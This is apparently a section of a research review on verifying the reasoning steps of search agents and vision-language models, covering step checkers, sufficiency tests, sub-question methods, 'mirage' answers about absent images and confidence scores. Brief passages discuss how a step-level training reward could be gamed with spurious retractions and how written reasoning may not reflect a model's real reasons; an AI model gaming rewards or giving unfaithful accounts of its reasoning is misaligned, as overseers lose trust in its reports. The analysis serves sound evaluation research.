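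Ji and colleagues accept that StepGap ties on F1 with the version built only from language-model calls, but they favor StepGap because of what happened when they removed parts of each. They report that each removal they tried made StepGap worse, whereas three of four removals improved the other version. They take this as a sign that the other version's parts were hiding one another's mistakes. However, they removed only stages A and E from StepGap, one at a time, and the scores without Stage A are identical to those in a row for the other checker, which may be a copying error. A larger comparison on 1,000 steps used labels from the same combination of models that StepGap runs on, so it tests consistency more than accuracy.

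One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to say what counts as support. The question is how many passengers the airline operating in Whitehorse, Yukon, handled in 2012, but the document gives the number for the whole terminal. The all-language-model version flagged the mismatch. StepGap accepted the quote, and the paper counts that as correct because only one commercial airline flies from the terminal. The quoted evidence doesn't include that fact, so under a stricter reading the flag would be correct. *SAFE* (2026), another system that checks reasoning step by step, instructs its verifier not to use any outside knowledge.

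Stronger models seem to be better checkers. For *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people label 2,044 steps from 437 chains of thought. Half of the source datasets consist of multi-hop questions and half of logic exams. The average step-level F1 was 81.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 78.5 for GPT-5.4 and 77.5 for the open model Gemma 4 31B. The paper does not spell out whether F1 is again computed for the unsupported steps. If it is, flagging every step would average about 55, so these models can tell supported steps from unsupported ones. The sample was also hard, because the researchers selected chains on which three model judges had disagreed.

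The same experiments support listing error types in the prompt. When Pham and colleagues removed the list and asked only whether each step was supported, Gemma's score fell from 77.5 to 68.8 and Qwen3.5-27B's fell from 74.6 to 68.7. It is less clear whether the checker should see the whole chain at once. When the models judged one step at a time and saw only the earlier steps, Gemma's score fell by ten points and Qwen's rose by one.

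### Why question-level F1 rewards flagging everything

A developer might prefer to score the checker by question: did it flag at least one step in each chain that ended in a wrong answer? On this measure, a correct detection is a wrong answer with a flag, and a false alarm is a right answer with a flag. If w is the share of wrong answers, a checker that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of w, so

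question-level F1 = 2w / (1 + w)

In the StepGap test, 69 of the 82 answers were wrong, so w is 0.84 and the formula gives 0.91. StepGap scored 81.2. A checker that used GPT-5-mini at every stage scored 91.4 by labelling 87.8% of the steps as irrelevant evidence and never using the other two labels. Ji and colleagues call this the Q-F1 trap and recommend using step-level F1 with balanced accuracy. The formula also applies to steps, with the share of gaps in place of w, so step-level F1 alone has the same weakness.

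The question-level counts can also be used to test the most obvious rule for abstaining: withhold an answer if any of its steps is flagged. The paper reports flags on 56 of the 69 wrong answers and 12 of the 13 right ones. These counts reproduce the score of the all-language-model version, so they may belong to it rather than to StepGap. Under this rule, the system would give 14 answers, 13 of them wrong. Selective risk would rise from 84% to 93%, and coverage would drop to 17%.

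For this weak model and this checker, a flag did not help to tell right answers from wrong ones, though thirteen right answers are too few for a general conclusion. The result also depends on whether a lucky answer should be withheld, since the paper attributes the flags on right answers to a lack of support in the documents. Some false alarms occurred on questions such as which of two people died later. The agent has to combine two documents to answer, but the entailment model compares the answer with one document at a time and finds it unsupported. Wrong answers most often went unflagged because the evidence gave a less precise fact, such as a year when the question asked for a full date.

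### Using the checker as a training reward

A checker can also influence how a model reasons in the first place. Ji and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, which usually rewards a search agent only for a correct final answer. They added two rewards for each step:

total reward = 1 if the final answer is right + sum over steps (gap reward + repair reward)

The gap reward is +0.20 for a step without a gap, −0.05 for a missing bridge and −0.10 for irrelevant evidence. A contradicted claim earns +0.05 because, in a trial that penalized contradictions, the model avoided them by making vaguer claims that were harder to check. After a gap, the repair reward is +0.10 for a new search, +0.15 for a retraction, −0.15 for ignoring the gap and −0.05 for repeating nearly the same query.

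Averaged over three training runs, the share of answers that matched the reference rose from 32.1% with the ordinary reward to 35.4% with the full one. The paper's headline gain of 5.6 points uses a single, weaker run as its baseline. A reward based only on whether there were gaps, regardless of type, reached 31.0%, which suggests that distinguishing the types of gap mattered. But on Llama-3.1-8B, the full reward lowered the score from 28.1% to 25.4%. The researchers had tuned the reward sizes on Qwen and suspect that those sizes do not suit Llama.

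The design could be gamed. Five steps without a gap together count for as much as a correct answer, and a search step counts as having no gap if the checker finds no quote for it. The program recognises a retraction by a phrase such as "wait" or "I was wrong", together with a change in the claim. Ji and colleagues mention the risk of spurious retractions and saw none in runs of 200 iterations, but their full training runs lasted 3,000 iterations.

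Pham and colleagues found a similar benefit with a checker of their own. Rewarding Qwen3-1.7B only for its answers improved them, but the score for how well the evidence supported its steps fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for supported steps raised that score to 74.6 and improved the answers a little further. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions gained less. One of the two models that judged support had also helped label the checker's training data, so part of the gain may reflect that model's preferences, although the other judge gave similar scores.

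Neither reward directly trains a model to abstain. In the StepGap experiment, a justified "cannot be determined" earns the small reward for a step without a gap, but as a final answer it doesn't match the reference and loses the full point. Training a model to abstain when the evidence is insufficient requires examples or rewards designed for that purpose.

### Splitting the claim before the reasoning starts

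StepGap checks only the steps that the agent wrote. The system by Abdaljalil and colleagues instead splits the question or claim into conditions that the evidence would have to meet. If the split is complete, the check covers an awkward step even when the model skips it in its reasoning.

For each condition c, an entailment model reads every sentence e of the evidence separately and the system keeps the highest probabilities:

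support(c) = highest P(e entails c) over all sentences
contradiction(c) = highest P(e contradicts c) over all sentences

A condition counts as contradicted if its contradiction score passes a fixed threshold, regardless of its support score. Otherwise, it counts as supported if its support score passes a separate threshold, and as missing evidence if it doesn't.

The method looks for support only in single sentences, so it can miss support that is spread over two. Suppose one sentence of an abstract reports that a trial enrolled 40 adults, and the next adds that half of them took the drug. Together they entail that 20 adults took it, but neither does alone. StepGap's last stage has the same problem with comparisons. *SAFE* compares a step with the retrieved passages and the earlier steps together, which allows for such combinations. But if an earlier step was itself unsupported, a valid inference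 from it can pass unless the checker also treats the new step as doubtful.

Splitting questions into conditions lowered accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. When Abdaljalil and colleagues checked each question as one condition instead, accuracy with every question answered rose from 35% to 55% with GPT-5.2 and from 37.5% to 55% with Mistral Large. They attribute the lower error without splitting to more cautious abstention, but that cannot explain a gain when the system never abstains. A more likely reason is that a single contradicted condition leads to a "no", so splitting gives the entailment model more chances to wrongly detect a contradiction.

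The confidence from these checks also didn't help much at high coverage. When the system withheld the least confident fifth of its answers on PubMedQA, the error rate among the rest was slightly higher than with no abstention for all six models. The error rate fell at lower coverage.

SciFact, the set of scientific claims in the same study, gives even less support. A version of the system that never looked at the evidence scored 100% on it, and a version that always had to give a definite verdict scored 0%. These scores are possible only if the correct label for every test claim was "not enough information". The full system was about 40% accurate, so it wrongly gave a definite verdict on about 60% of the claims.

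Splitting still leaves a record of which condition failed, even if it does not make the verdict more accurate.

### Checking the whole context for sufficiency

A system can also check the evidence before it produces any sub-answers, using a test that, unlike an entailment check, needs no candidate answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it contains the information needed for a definitive answer to the question. For multi-hop questions, the context must contain both the facts and the connections between them. For example, a context that says only that Bob's mother was born in New York is insufficient to answer where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

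On 115 human-labelled examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged whether the text was sufficient to answer the question 93% of the time after seeing one worked example. An entailment model that was given the correct answer to look for was right 83% of the time, but most real systems wouldn't have the correct answer to give it. The set of examples is also small.

A transcription of the pharmacy sign with the covered Saturday line would be insufficient context, and a sufficiency check could catch this before the assistant starts reasoning. The sign with the footnote provides sufficient context, but the model may misread it. A sufficiency check would not catch that error, so the system also needs to check the reasoning steps. Sufficient context can also be false, as when a document gives the wrong opening time and leads to a wrong answer.

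Insufficient contexts are common. In the multi-hop dataset MuSiQue, which supplies a fixed set of passages with each question, the Gemini rater judged 55.4% of contexts insufficient, even though the questions are supposed to be answerable. Joren and colleagues found that the models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient, so abstaining in all those cases would have lost many correct answers. When they instead used both the sufficiency verdict and the model's confidence to decide when to abstain, the share of given answers that were correct rose by 2% to 10%.

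### Right answers reached through unsupported steps

A model can reach the right answer without sufficient evidence, so an unsupported step does not always mean that the answer is wrong. In the test set of Pham and colleagues, 49.5% of the chains with at least one unsupported step still ended in the right answer. For multi-hop questions, the share was 51.6%. A system that abstained whenever a step was unsupported would withhold about as many right answers as wrong ones. These shares could be different in ordinary use, because the researchers chose chains that were hard to judge.

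The figure does not show how many of the unsupported steps mattered to the answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 chains of thought that contained an error but still reached the right answer. In eight of them, the model made the error in a side branch or corrected it before the conclusion. Seven errors concerned additional claims, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the requested result. Only two chains failed to give a valid argument for their answer. One of these was about how a mute changes the parameters of a violin model. Its answer was right only because the added mass also had an effect that the reasoning left out.

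These were errors of reasoning rather than claims missing from a document, and there were only 24 cases, so the proportion may not hold for search agents. Still, it suggests that a checker should establish whether the final answer relies on a step before treating the step as a reason to abstain. In the Ashdown example, an unsupported remark that the pharmacy was the oldest in the county would be an error, but the founder's birthplace does not depend on it.

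### When the written steps are not the real reasons

So far, "relies on" has meant that the written argument needs the step. It could also mean that the model used the step to reach its answer. To keep these meanings apart, Pham and colleagues distinguish context faithfulness (whether the evidence supports a step) from process faithfulness (whether the step reflects how the model decided). A model may write a step that accurately reflects how it decided but contradicts the document, or a well-supported step that played no part in its decision.

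Researchers test process faithfulness by changing the input or the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same after a supposedly essential step has changed, the model probably did not depend on that step. Pham and colleagues cite two examples from 2023, a study by Lanham and colleagues and one by Turpin and colleagues, whose title states their conclusion that *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Both studies are old for this field, and neither is evidence about how often current models' written reasoning is unfaithful.

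Step checking can still show that the evidence supports an answer when the model wrote its steps after choosing that answer. Suppose the agent remembered from its training that Clara Voss was born in Austria, and then wrote steps to justify this. If the documents entail each step, and the steps together entail "Austria", then the evidence supports the answer, however the model reached it. Similarly, a proof is valid even if the mathematician guessed the theorem first. Step checking can establish this support only if the checker also tests the last inference, from the sub-answers to the final answer.

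It does not extend to repairs. If the agent took "Austria" from memory, retracting a faulty step may leave the answer unchanged, and the agent may replace the step with one that only looks better. A reward for unflagged steps could encourage this. After a repair, the system should therefore check the final answer again rather than assume that correcting the step also corrected the answer.

Omissions are harder to deal with, because every step in a chain can be supported even though the chain leaves out a sentence that overturns them. For example, the footnote on the pharmacy sign gives an early closing time for the last Saturday of the month. A checker that works from short quotes could copy "Saturday hours are the same as weekday hours" and stop before that exception. The quote entails the sub-answer and the weekday line entails closing at eight, but the answer is wrong on the last Saturday.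 To catch this, the checker has to read the evidence around the quote and look for anything that would change the answer.

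## Checking sub-answers against an image

With text evidence, a checker can copy a sentence from a document and test whether it entails the sub-answer. A photo has no sentence to copy, so a model first has to describe it in words, and the description can be wrong.

Sub-answers about an image need two checks, one for perceptions and one for inferences. A perception describes what is in the image, for example that the weekday line on the pharmacy door reads 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. An inference draws a conclusion from earlier sub-answers, for example that the pharmacy is open at 7 p.m. on a Tuesday. An entailment model can check the inference using only the text of the earlier sub-answers, but checking the perception requires looking at the photo again. If the Saturday line is covered in the photo and the assistant writes that it also reads 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., the inference that follows is valid, so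 only a check of the perception could stop the answer.

Transcribing the whole photo first doesn't avoid the problem. A model that invents the Saturday hours in its reasoning may also invent them in the transcript, and they would then count as evidence in every later text check.

### Asking the vision model more questions

One way to look again is to ask the same vision-language model more questions. *Selective "Selective Prediction"* (Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method, called ReCoVERR, to fix a system that abstained too often. Without it, and with selective risk limited to 10%, BLIP2 (2023) withheld 94% of its right answers and answered fewer than 4% of the questions in A-OKVQA, a set of photo questions that require common sense or outside knowledge.

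Yet BLIP2 was often confident about a simpler question on the same photo. In one example, it had low confidence in its answer that a floor had tiles of two colours. When asked which colours the tiles were, it answered "red and white" with high confidence, which also answers the first question.

ReCoVERR looks for such sub-answers before it abstains. Let r be the selective risk that the user tolerates. The steps are:

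1. The vision-language model answers the question. If its confidence reaches the threshold for r, the system gives the answer and stops.
2. Otherwise, a language model rewrites the question and answer as a statement H, such as "The floor has two tile colours".
3. Other vision models list the objects in the photo and describe parts of it, which provides some initial evidence.
4. GPT-3.5, which does not see the photo, writes ten sub-questions, and the vision-language model answers them.
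5. The system keeps a sub-answer as reliable if the model's confidence in it is at least 1 − r.
6. The system turns each reliable sub-answer into a sentence S and keeps it as relevant if its truth makes a difference to H.
7. An entailment model reads all the relevant sentences together. If it gives H a probability of at least 0.9, the system gives the original answer. If not, the system returns to step 4, and after ten rounds it abstains.

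For step 6, the entailment model estimates how probable H is if S is true and if S is false:

relevance(S) = |P(H given S) − P(H given not S)|

The system keeps S if the result is at least 0.2.

In another example, ReCoVERR abstains. Asked which flag has the same colours as a bus in the photo, the model answers "U.K." with confidence 0.53. It then answers a sub-question by saying, with confidence 0.93, that the bus is yellow and blue. The British flag has no yellow, so the evidence does not entail the model's answer, and ReCoVERR withholds it. The Swedish and Ukrainian flags are both yellow and blue, so either country would be correct, but ReCoVERR can only give or withhold the original answer.

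The method depends on the models' confidence scores. For BLIP2 and a related model, InstructBLIP, Srinivasan and colleagues asked each model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" as the score. They also calibrated these scores by rescaling them on 12,000 training questions. The A-OKVQA results below use the rescaled scores for these two models. They also include LLaVA-1.5, whose confidence came from the probabilities of the words in its answer. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

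| Model | Tolerated risk | Coverage without and with ReCoVERR | Selective risk without and with ReCoVERR | Wrong among the extra answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 10% | 3.4%, 23.6% | 4.1%, 14.0% | 16% |
| InstructBLIP | 10% | 26.4%, 38.7% | 8.5%, 11.8% | 19% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10% | 25.1%, 45.4% | 8.2%, 11.3% | 15% |
| BLIP2 | 20% | 21.9%, 36.7% | 11.9%, 16.1% | 22% |
| InstructBLIP | 20% | 56.6%, 65.0% | 17.5%, 18.6% | 26% |
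| LLaVA-1.5 | 20% | 59.3%, 72.7% | 16.5%, 19.5% | 33% |

Coverage rose considerably, but so did risk. At a tolerance of 10%, ReCoVERR exceeded the limit with every model on this dataset and a second one, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that accuracy does not fall. At 20%, these three systems stayed within the limit only because the error rate among their original answers was below it. ReCoVERR is supposed to keep the error rate among the extra answers at or below r, and it missed that target in all six rows. With a penalty of L = 4, the accuracy of the extra answers in the lower three rows would be below Chow's threshold of 0.8, so those answers would lose points on average.

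Step 5 partly explains the overshoot. If H depends on two sub-answers, each with a 0.9 chance of being right, and their errors are independent, both have only a 0.81 chance of being right together, but the entailment model in step 7 treats both as true. A strict threshold still helps, since lowering it from 0.8 to 0.5 raised BLIP2's risk from 16.1% to 28.4%. Dropping the relevance test in step 6 made almost no difference to BLIP2.

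It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from asking questions. With only the initial evidence from step 3, BLIP2's coverage at 10% was already 23.4%, so ten rounds of questioning added almost nothing. For LLaVA-1.5, however, the questions raised coverage from 30.0% to 45.4%.

The experiments measure how well the method reduces over-abstention, but they do not cover questions that the photo doesn't give enough information to answer. The method has an obvious weakness on those questions, because the model that gave the doubtful answer also supplies the evidence for it. If GPT-3.5 generates a question about the Saturday line on the pharmacy sign, the vision model may reply "8 a.m. to 8 p.m." with high confidence. The reply would pass steps 5, 6 and 7, and the system would release an answer it would otherwise have withheld.

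### When sub-questions spoil right answers

Sub-questions can do harm even on answerable questions if the model is allowed to change its answer afterwards. In *Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA*, Khan, Kumar BG and colleagues (2023) had BLIP2 answer a question about an image, then a sub-question, then the original question again. When people wrote both the sub-questions and their answers, the smaller version of BLIP2 improved from 79.0% to 88.6% on 22,000 questions. When BLIP2 had to answer the same sub-questions itself, it reached 84.0%.

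The results were worse when a model also wrote the sub-questions. On A-OKVQA, the larger BLIP2 corrected 14.1% of its wrong answers this way but changed 26.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. It had been right on 53% of the questions, so its accuracy would drop by about seven percentage points. On SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, it changed an even larger share of its right answers to wrong ones, 30.4%, but its accuracy still came out about nine points higher because only 22.6% of its original answers had been right.

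Khan and colleagues call this the second-guessing problem. Their remedy, selective decomposition, has the model reconsider an answer only if its confidence in that answer is below a threshold. On A-OKVQA, the larger BLIP2 gained 1.9 points when it reconsidered the least confident quarter of its answers. The gain was about 25 points on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, but the model had started at 5% accuracy and reconsidered 99% of its answers, so the method was barely selective there. Both gains were measured at the best possible threshold for each dataset, so a developer who has to fix the threshold in advance should expect smaller gains.

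Some of the improvements had little to do with what the sub-questions meant. When the researchers scrambled the words of the human-written sub-questions and answers, the smaller BLIP2 kept 5.9 points of its 9.6-point gain. On a test of matching captions to images, where random guessing scores 50%, sub-questions from a tiny language model, many of them gibberish, raised the larger BLIP2 from 46.5% to about 69%. An improved answer after a sub-question is therefore weak evidence that the sub-answer supports that answer.

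Selective decomposition never abstains. It tries doubtful questions a second time and gives whatever answer comes out. A system has to test whether sub-answers match the image before it can use them as grounds for abstaining.

### Judging each perception

*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, December 2025) uses a separate, stronger vision-language model to judge whether a chain of thought matches the image. The judge first writes a detailed description of the image. It then splits the chain of thought into steps, labels each one as perception or reasoning, and decides whether the image supports each perception. It doesn't check the reasoning steps this way, because there is nothing in the image to compare them with. The main measure is the unfaithful perception rate, the share of perceptions that do not match the image.

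Two of the researchers annotated 300 chains to test the judges. The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, agreed closely with them on how many perceptions a chain contained (a correlation of 0.93) and less closely on how many were unfaithful (0.69). These correlations compare counts for each chain, so a judge and a person who each found one false perception would match even if they had picked different steps. That is good enough for comparing models, but it doesn't show that the judge picks the right step, which matters when a system must decide which sub-answer to reject as unreliable.

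The researchers then used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge to find the first unfaithful perception in the reasoning of ThinkLite-VL, a small reasoning model for images, so that it could be repaired. ThinkLite-VL had up to three attempts to rewrite that step, then continued from there. On HallusionBench, a set of deceptive images, the unfaithful perception rate fell from 22.0% to 7.9% and accuracy rose from 55.3% to 64.3%. On two other datasets, the rate also fell and accuracy rose by four or five points. With another model, OpenVLThinker, the method reduced unfaithful perceptions but lowered accuracy by three points.

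The small model ThinkLite-VL checked its own steps less effectively than Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked them. On MMVP, one of the other datasets, self-checking reduced ThinkLite-VL's unfaithful perception rate from 8.4% to 6.5%, while checking by Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced it to 1.7%. The larger drop may be overstated, because Claude 4 Sonnet did the final scoring and two models from the same family may miss the same errors.

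The judge flagged 5,532 steps, and for 2,217 of them (40%), none of the three rewrites passed. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that in these cases the model probably cannot see what it needs to in the image. Their system keeps the last rewrite and continues to an answer. In a system that can abstain, three failed rewrites would be a strong reason to do so, or to pass the image to a better model.

### Scoring claimed objects

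A cheaper check looks only at the objects that a step mentions. In *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*, from November 2025, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to list the objects in each step and two small vision models to look for them. One estimates the probability e that the object exists anywhere in the image. The other tries to draw a box around it and reports its confidence b in the best box. The combined score is

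c = 0.7 · e + 0.3 · b

A score above 0.6 counts as 1, a score below 0.4 counts as 0, and scores in between stay the same. A step's score is the average over its objects, and the chain's score is the average over its steps. If a step scores too low, the model has to rewrite it using the search results.

With this method, the average chain score over four datasets rose from 48.2 to 58.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 46.6 to 56.9 for InternVL3-8B and from 45.7 to 51.7 for a LLaVA model. Accuracy on RealWorldQA, one of the four, rose by 4.4 points for Qwen and stayed within half a point for the other two models. Each chain on that dataset took Qwen 14.0 seconds instead of 4.7.

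The rise in the score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same score determines which steps the model rewrites. A model that learns from the search results which objects the detectors can find will mention more of them. Human checkers found the lists of objects accurate, but nobody compared the scores with human judgments on a large scale.

Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the check mainly tests whether objects exist and leaves their properties and relations for later work. A detector can easily draw a box around the sign on the pharmacy door, so a step claiming that the sign gives Saturday hours of 8 to 8 could get full marks even if those hours are wrong. The formula also has no term for negation, so a step that correctly denies seeing any cars loses points if "cars" is on its list.

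The system's Abstain function only keeps it from treating a particular object as present. The model still answers the question.

### Answers with no image at all

All these checks assume that the model has looked at an image and may have misread it. In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues tested what happens when there is no image. They wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories from medicine to street scenes, and sent them to the models without the pictures. A typical question asks what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows. The prompt did not mention that the picture was missing. If a model described visual details without expressing doubt, the researchers counted the reply as a mirage.

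The right reply to each question was to point out that no image had arrived. Every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, instead produced mirages on more than 60% of the questions on average. With the extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Newer models may be better at this, judging by Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview on absent attachments, though not all of those prompts were about images.

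The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. Across all five kinds combined, its invented findings were much more often diseases than normal results, and they included heart attacks and melanoma, which call for immediate action. A patient whose photo of a mole fails to upload could therefore still get a cancer diagnosis.

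Many mirages are correct, which makes them hard to notice. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six standard benchmarks with and without their images or videos. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images or videos. That figure includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with images would keep 71% of that accuracy by guessing at random.

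The paper also claims that for every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added, but not all of its counts fit this. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of 1,042 microscopy questions (32%) correctly without images and 68.8% with them, so the images added about 37 points. The counts may come from a separate run. Either way, the images improve the models' accuracy a lot, which the researchers do not deny.

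They also removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without its image, which left only about a quarter of the questions on three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the microscopy questions, with images, then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The low score partly reflects the selection, because the filter removes questions whose answer is easy to guess and keeps those where the obvious guess is wrong. The drop therefore doesn't prove that the model had barely been using the images.

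### Descriptions that do not come from the image

Asadi and colleagues took a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images and trained it on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray dataset, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same dataset, it beat all the leading vision-language models and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average, because it had learned patterns in how the questions were written. It also produced explanations that described the X-rays, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

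A fluent description in a chain of thought is therefore no evidence that the model used the image. The phrase "the Saturday line reads 8 a.m. to 8 p.m." looks the same whether the assistant read it or made it up. A longer or more detailed description is no better evidence, since the invented descriptions included licence plates and expiry dates.

The judges described earlier in this section compare each description with the image, so they do better than a reader with only the reasoning chain. They can catch a false description, and if an invented one happens to be true, the image at least supports it. But the judges are also vision-language models. If a larger system fails to pass the image to the first model, the judge may not receive it either, and may then invent a description that agrees with the first model's.

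A more direct test is to run the question again without the image, or with another image, and compare the replies. If the reply doesn't change, the image probably made no difference. The test can raise false alarms, because a model that did read the image may still give the answer it would have guessed without it. In a companion study, Asadi and colleagues describe a system for heart scans built on such comparisons. They report that it produced no mirages and kept its diagnostic accuracy.

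The wording of the second run matters. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks than when they left the image out without saying so. They suspect that a model that assumes the image is there draws on hidden patterns that it does not use when told to guess. This explanation is speculative, but either way, a test that announces the missing image will underestimate how much the model can answer without it.

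### Probes for mirages

A model's activations might reveal whether it used the image when its words do not. In *Mirage Probes* (June 2026), Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for such a signal, mainly in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct. Unlike the tests with absent images, they studied replies given with the image present.

A reply alone doesn't show whether the model used the image, so the researchers needed a substitute label. They ran each question with and without its image. If both runs gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the reply mirage-like. If the run without the image admitted that it needed one, they labelled the reply with the image not mirage-like. They excluded all other cases. To keep probes from just learning the topics of the questions, they also reworded each question four times and looked for versions about the same image that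 received opposite labels.

On these matched pairs, simple probes trained on activations from the run with the image were right between 57% and 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier given only the words of the replies scored between 45% and 67%, and the probe did better in each comparison. The activations therefore seem to carry some signal beyond the wording, but it is far too weak to be the only basis for deciding when a system should abstain.

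Probes that use the difference between the activations with and without the image scored much better, from 71% to 97%. Ben-Levi and colleagues recommend them for detecting mirages. But the labels come from comparing the same two runs. If the run without the image contains the words "I cannot see an image", the label is "not mirage-like", and a probe that uses the activations from that run may be detecting only that admission. A developer who can run the model twice might do just as well by comparing the two replies directly.

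The study also proposes two causes of mirages. A model may answer from the text of the question alone, or it may form a false picture and answer from that. The main evidence is that probes worked best on the radiology questions in VQA-RAD, the only one of the three benchmarks where the text of the question did not make the Ovis model more confident of the right answer. The researchers conclude that something other than the text must cause the radiology mirages, and suggest false pictures. However, a habit of giving the same default answer to yes-or-no questions could have similar effects. The researchers call their account a hypothesis and say that testing it would require altering the activations.

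### Filling in a likely image

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, published in October 2026, trace mirages to the way these models learn. In training, a model sees an image V and a question Q and has to predict the answer A. Suppose one model uses the image as well as possible and another ignores it and predicts as well as possible from the question. The second model's average loss is higher by

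H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, given what stands after the bar. The difference measures how much the image reveals that the question does not.

Training penalizes a model less for ignoring an image when the answers are easier to predict without it. If nine out of ten training questions about fractures have the answer "yes", and the X-ray always shows the correct answer, a model that ignores the X-ray loses only 0.47 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if the answers were evenly split.

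Training also contains no questions with a missing or mismatched image, so nothing in it determines what the model should do in that case. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model then behaves as if it averaged over the images that usually go with such a question:

p(a | q, no image) = sum over images v of p(a | q, v) · p(v | q)

p(v | q) is the probability of the image v given the question q. If one kind of image is much more likely than the rest, the model answers as if it had been shown that kind of image.

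In the pharmacy example, the patient's question might lead the model to draw on signs like those in its training data. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of these signs show the shop closing at eight on Saturday, 30% at six and 10% at one. The model would then give "yes, it is open at 7 p.m." a probability of 0.6 without having seen an image of the door. This also explains the alarming diagnoses. People tend to publish medical images because they show something noteworthy, so the most likely image for a question about a mole shows a dangerous one.

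The first part of this argument is a proof, but the averaging is an assumption. A model that answered directly from the text, without anything like an image in between, could give many of the same replies. In both versions, training never taught the model to decline, and the researchers set out to change that.

### Training with missing and wrong images

The TIDE method trains a model in two stages. The first stage trains only the component that passes visual information to the language model, so that the model learns to match a question with its own image rather than with wrong ones. In the second stage, the model sees each question four times: with the right image, with a blank one, with a wrong image of the same kind (another chest X-ray, say) and with an image from a different field. It learns to answer when the image is right and to decline in the other three cases. The training set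 has 3,000 questions and therefore 12,000 examples.

The researchers tested the method on 1,000 other questions from ten fields, again with four images each. GPT-5.5 judged the replies using a caption of the image the model had actually received, so a model could avoid a mirage either by declining or by describing what was in the wrong image. The researchers trained ten models, some of them several times with different random seeds, for 15 runs in total. Before training, the models produced mirages on 45.0% to 88.2% of the blank and wrong images. Afterwards, the range was 2.9% to 18.1%, with no mirages on blank images.

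The images seem to make the difference, since teaching the models to refuse in general did not have this effect. On MMStar, a benchmark not used in training, mirages fell from 38.0% to 5.2% and accuracy stayed within one point of the original model's. The theory explains less of the improvement. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a certain way of contrasting images rules out models that ignore them, but the first stage uses a different contrast. When they trained with the one from the proof, mirages stayed close to their original level.

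The drawback is over-abstention, where the model wrongly declines to answer about valid images. Its rate is hard to predict. In four runs of the same recipe on one model, differing only in random seed, it ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. A developer would have to measure this for each trained copy before releasing it.

Most of the remaining mirages occurred with wrong images of the right kind. The model has to detect, for example, that a chest X-ray doesn't contain the information needed to answer the question. Even people find this difficult to judge, and two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 with blank images.

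The pharmacy door example is even harder because the patient's photo shows the right door, but a poster hides one line of the sign. None of the four kinds of training image resembles this. A model that has learned to decline when the whole image is wrong may still guess a single hidden line. Teaching it not to guess would probably require photos in which only the relevant detail is hidden.

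## From confidence in each step to confidence in the answer

After checking its sub-answers, a system can assign each one a confidence score. To decide whether to give its final answer, it has to combine those scores. The result depends on how it measured them and how it assumes errors in different steps are related.

### Four sources of confidence

The cheapest source is the probability that a model gives to each token it writes. Donaldson, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines*, describe a common formula for a passage of L tokens:

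q = exp((log p₁ + … + log p_L) / L)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token given everything before it, and so on up to the last. Dividing by L stops long passages from scoring low just for being long. The formula measures how predictable the wording is, so "8 a.m. to 8 p.m." can score high for a pharmacy sign even when the model cannot read the line.

A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which works with any model. Self-consistency takes more computation because the model answers several times, with some randomness. The confidence is the share of runs that agree. If seven out of ten runs give eight o'clock as the pharmacy's closing time, the confidence is 0.7. The last source is P(True), the probability of "yes" when the model judges its own answer. ReCoVERR used this score for BLIP2.

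The usual measure for comparing such scores is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026) tested 14 scores on five search agents built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 500 questions from each of three datasets. Four scores based on token probabilities averaged between 0.46 and 0.58, while self-consistency averaged 0.74 and P(True) 0.77. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, 2026) measured stated confidence, which the first study did not test, using Llama-3.1-70B on MuSiQue. Stated confidence reached 0.69, compared with 0.77 for self-consistency.

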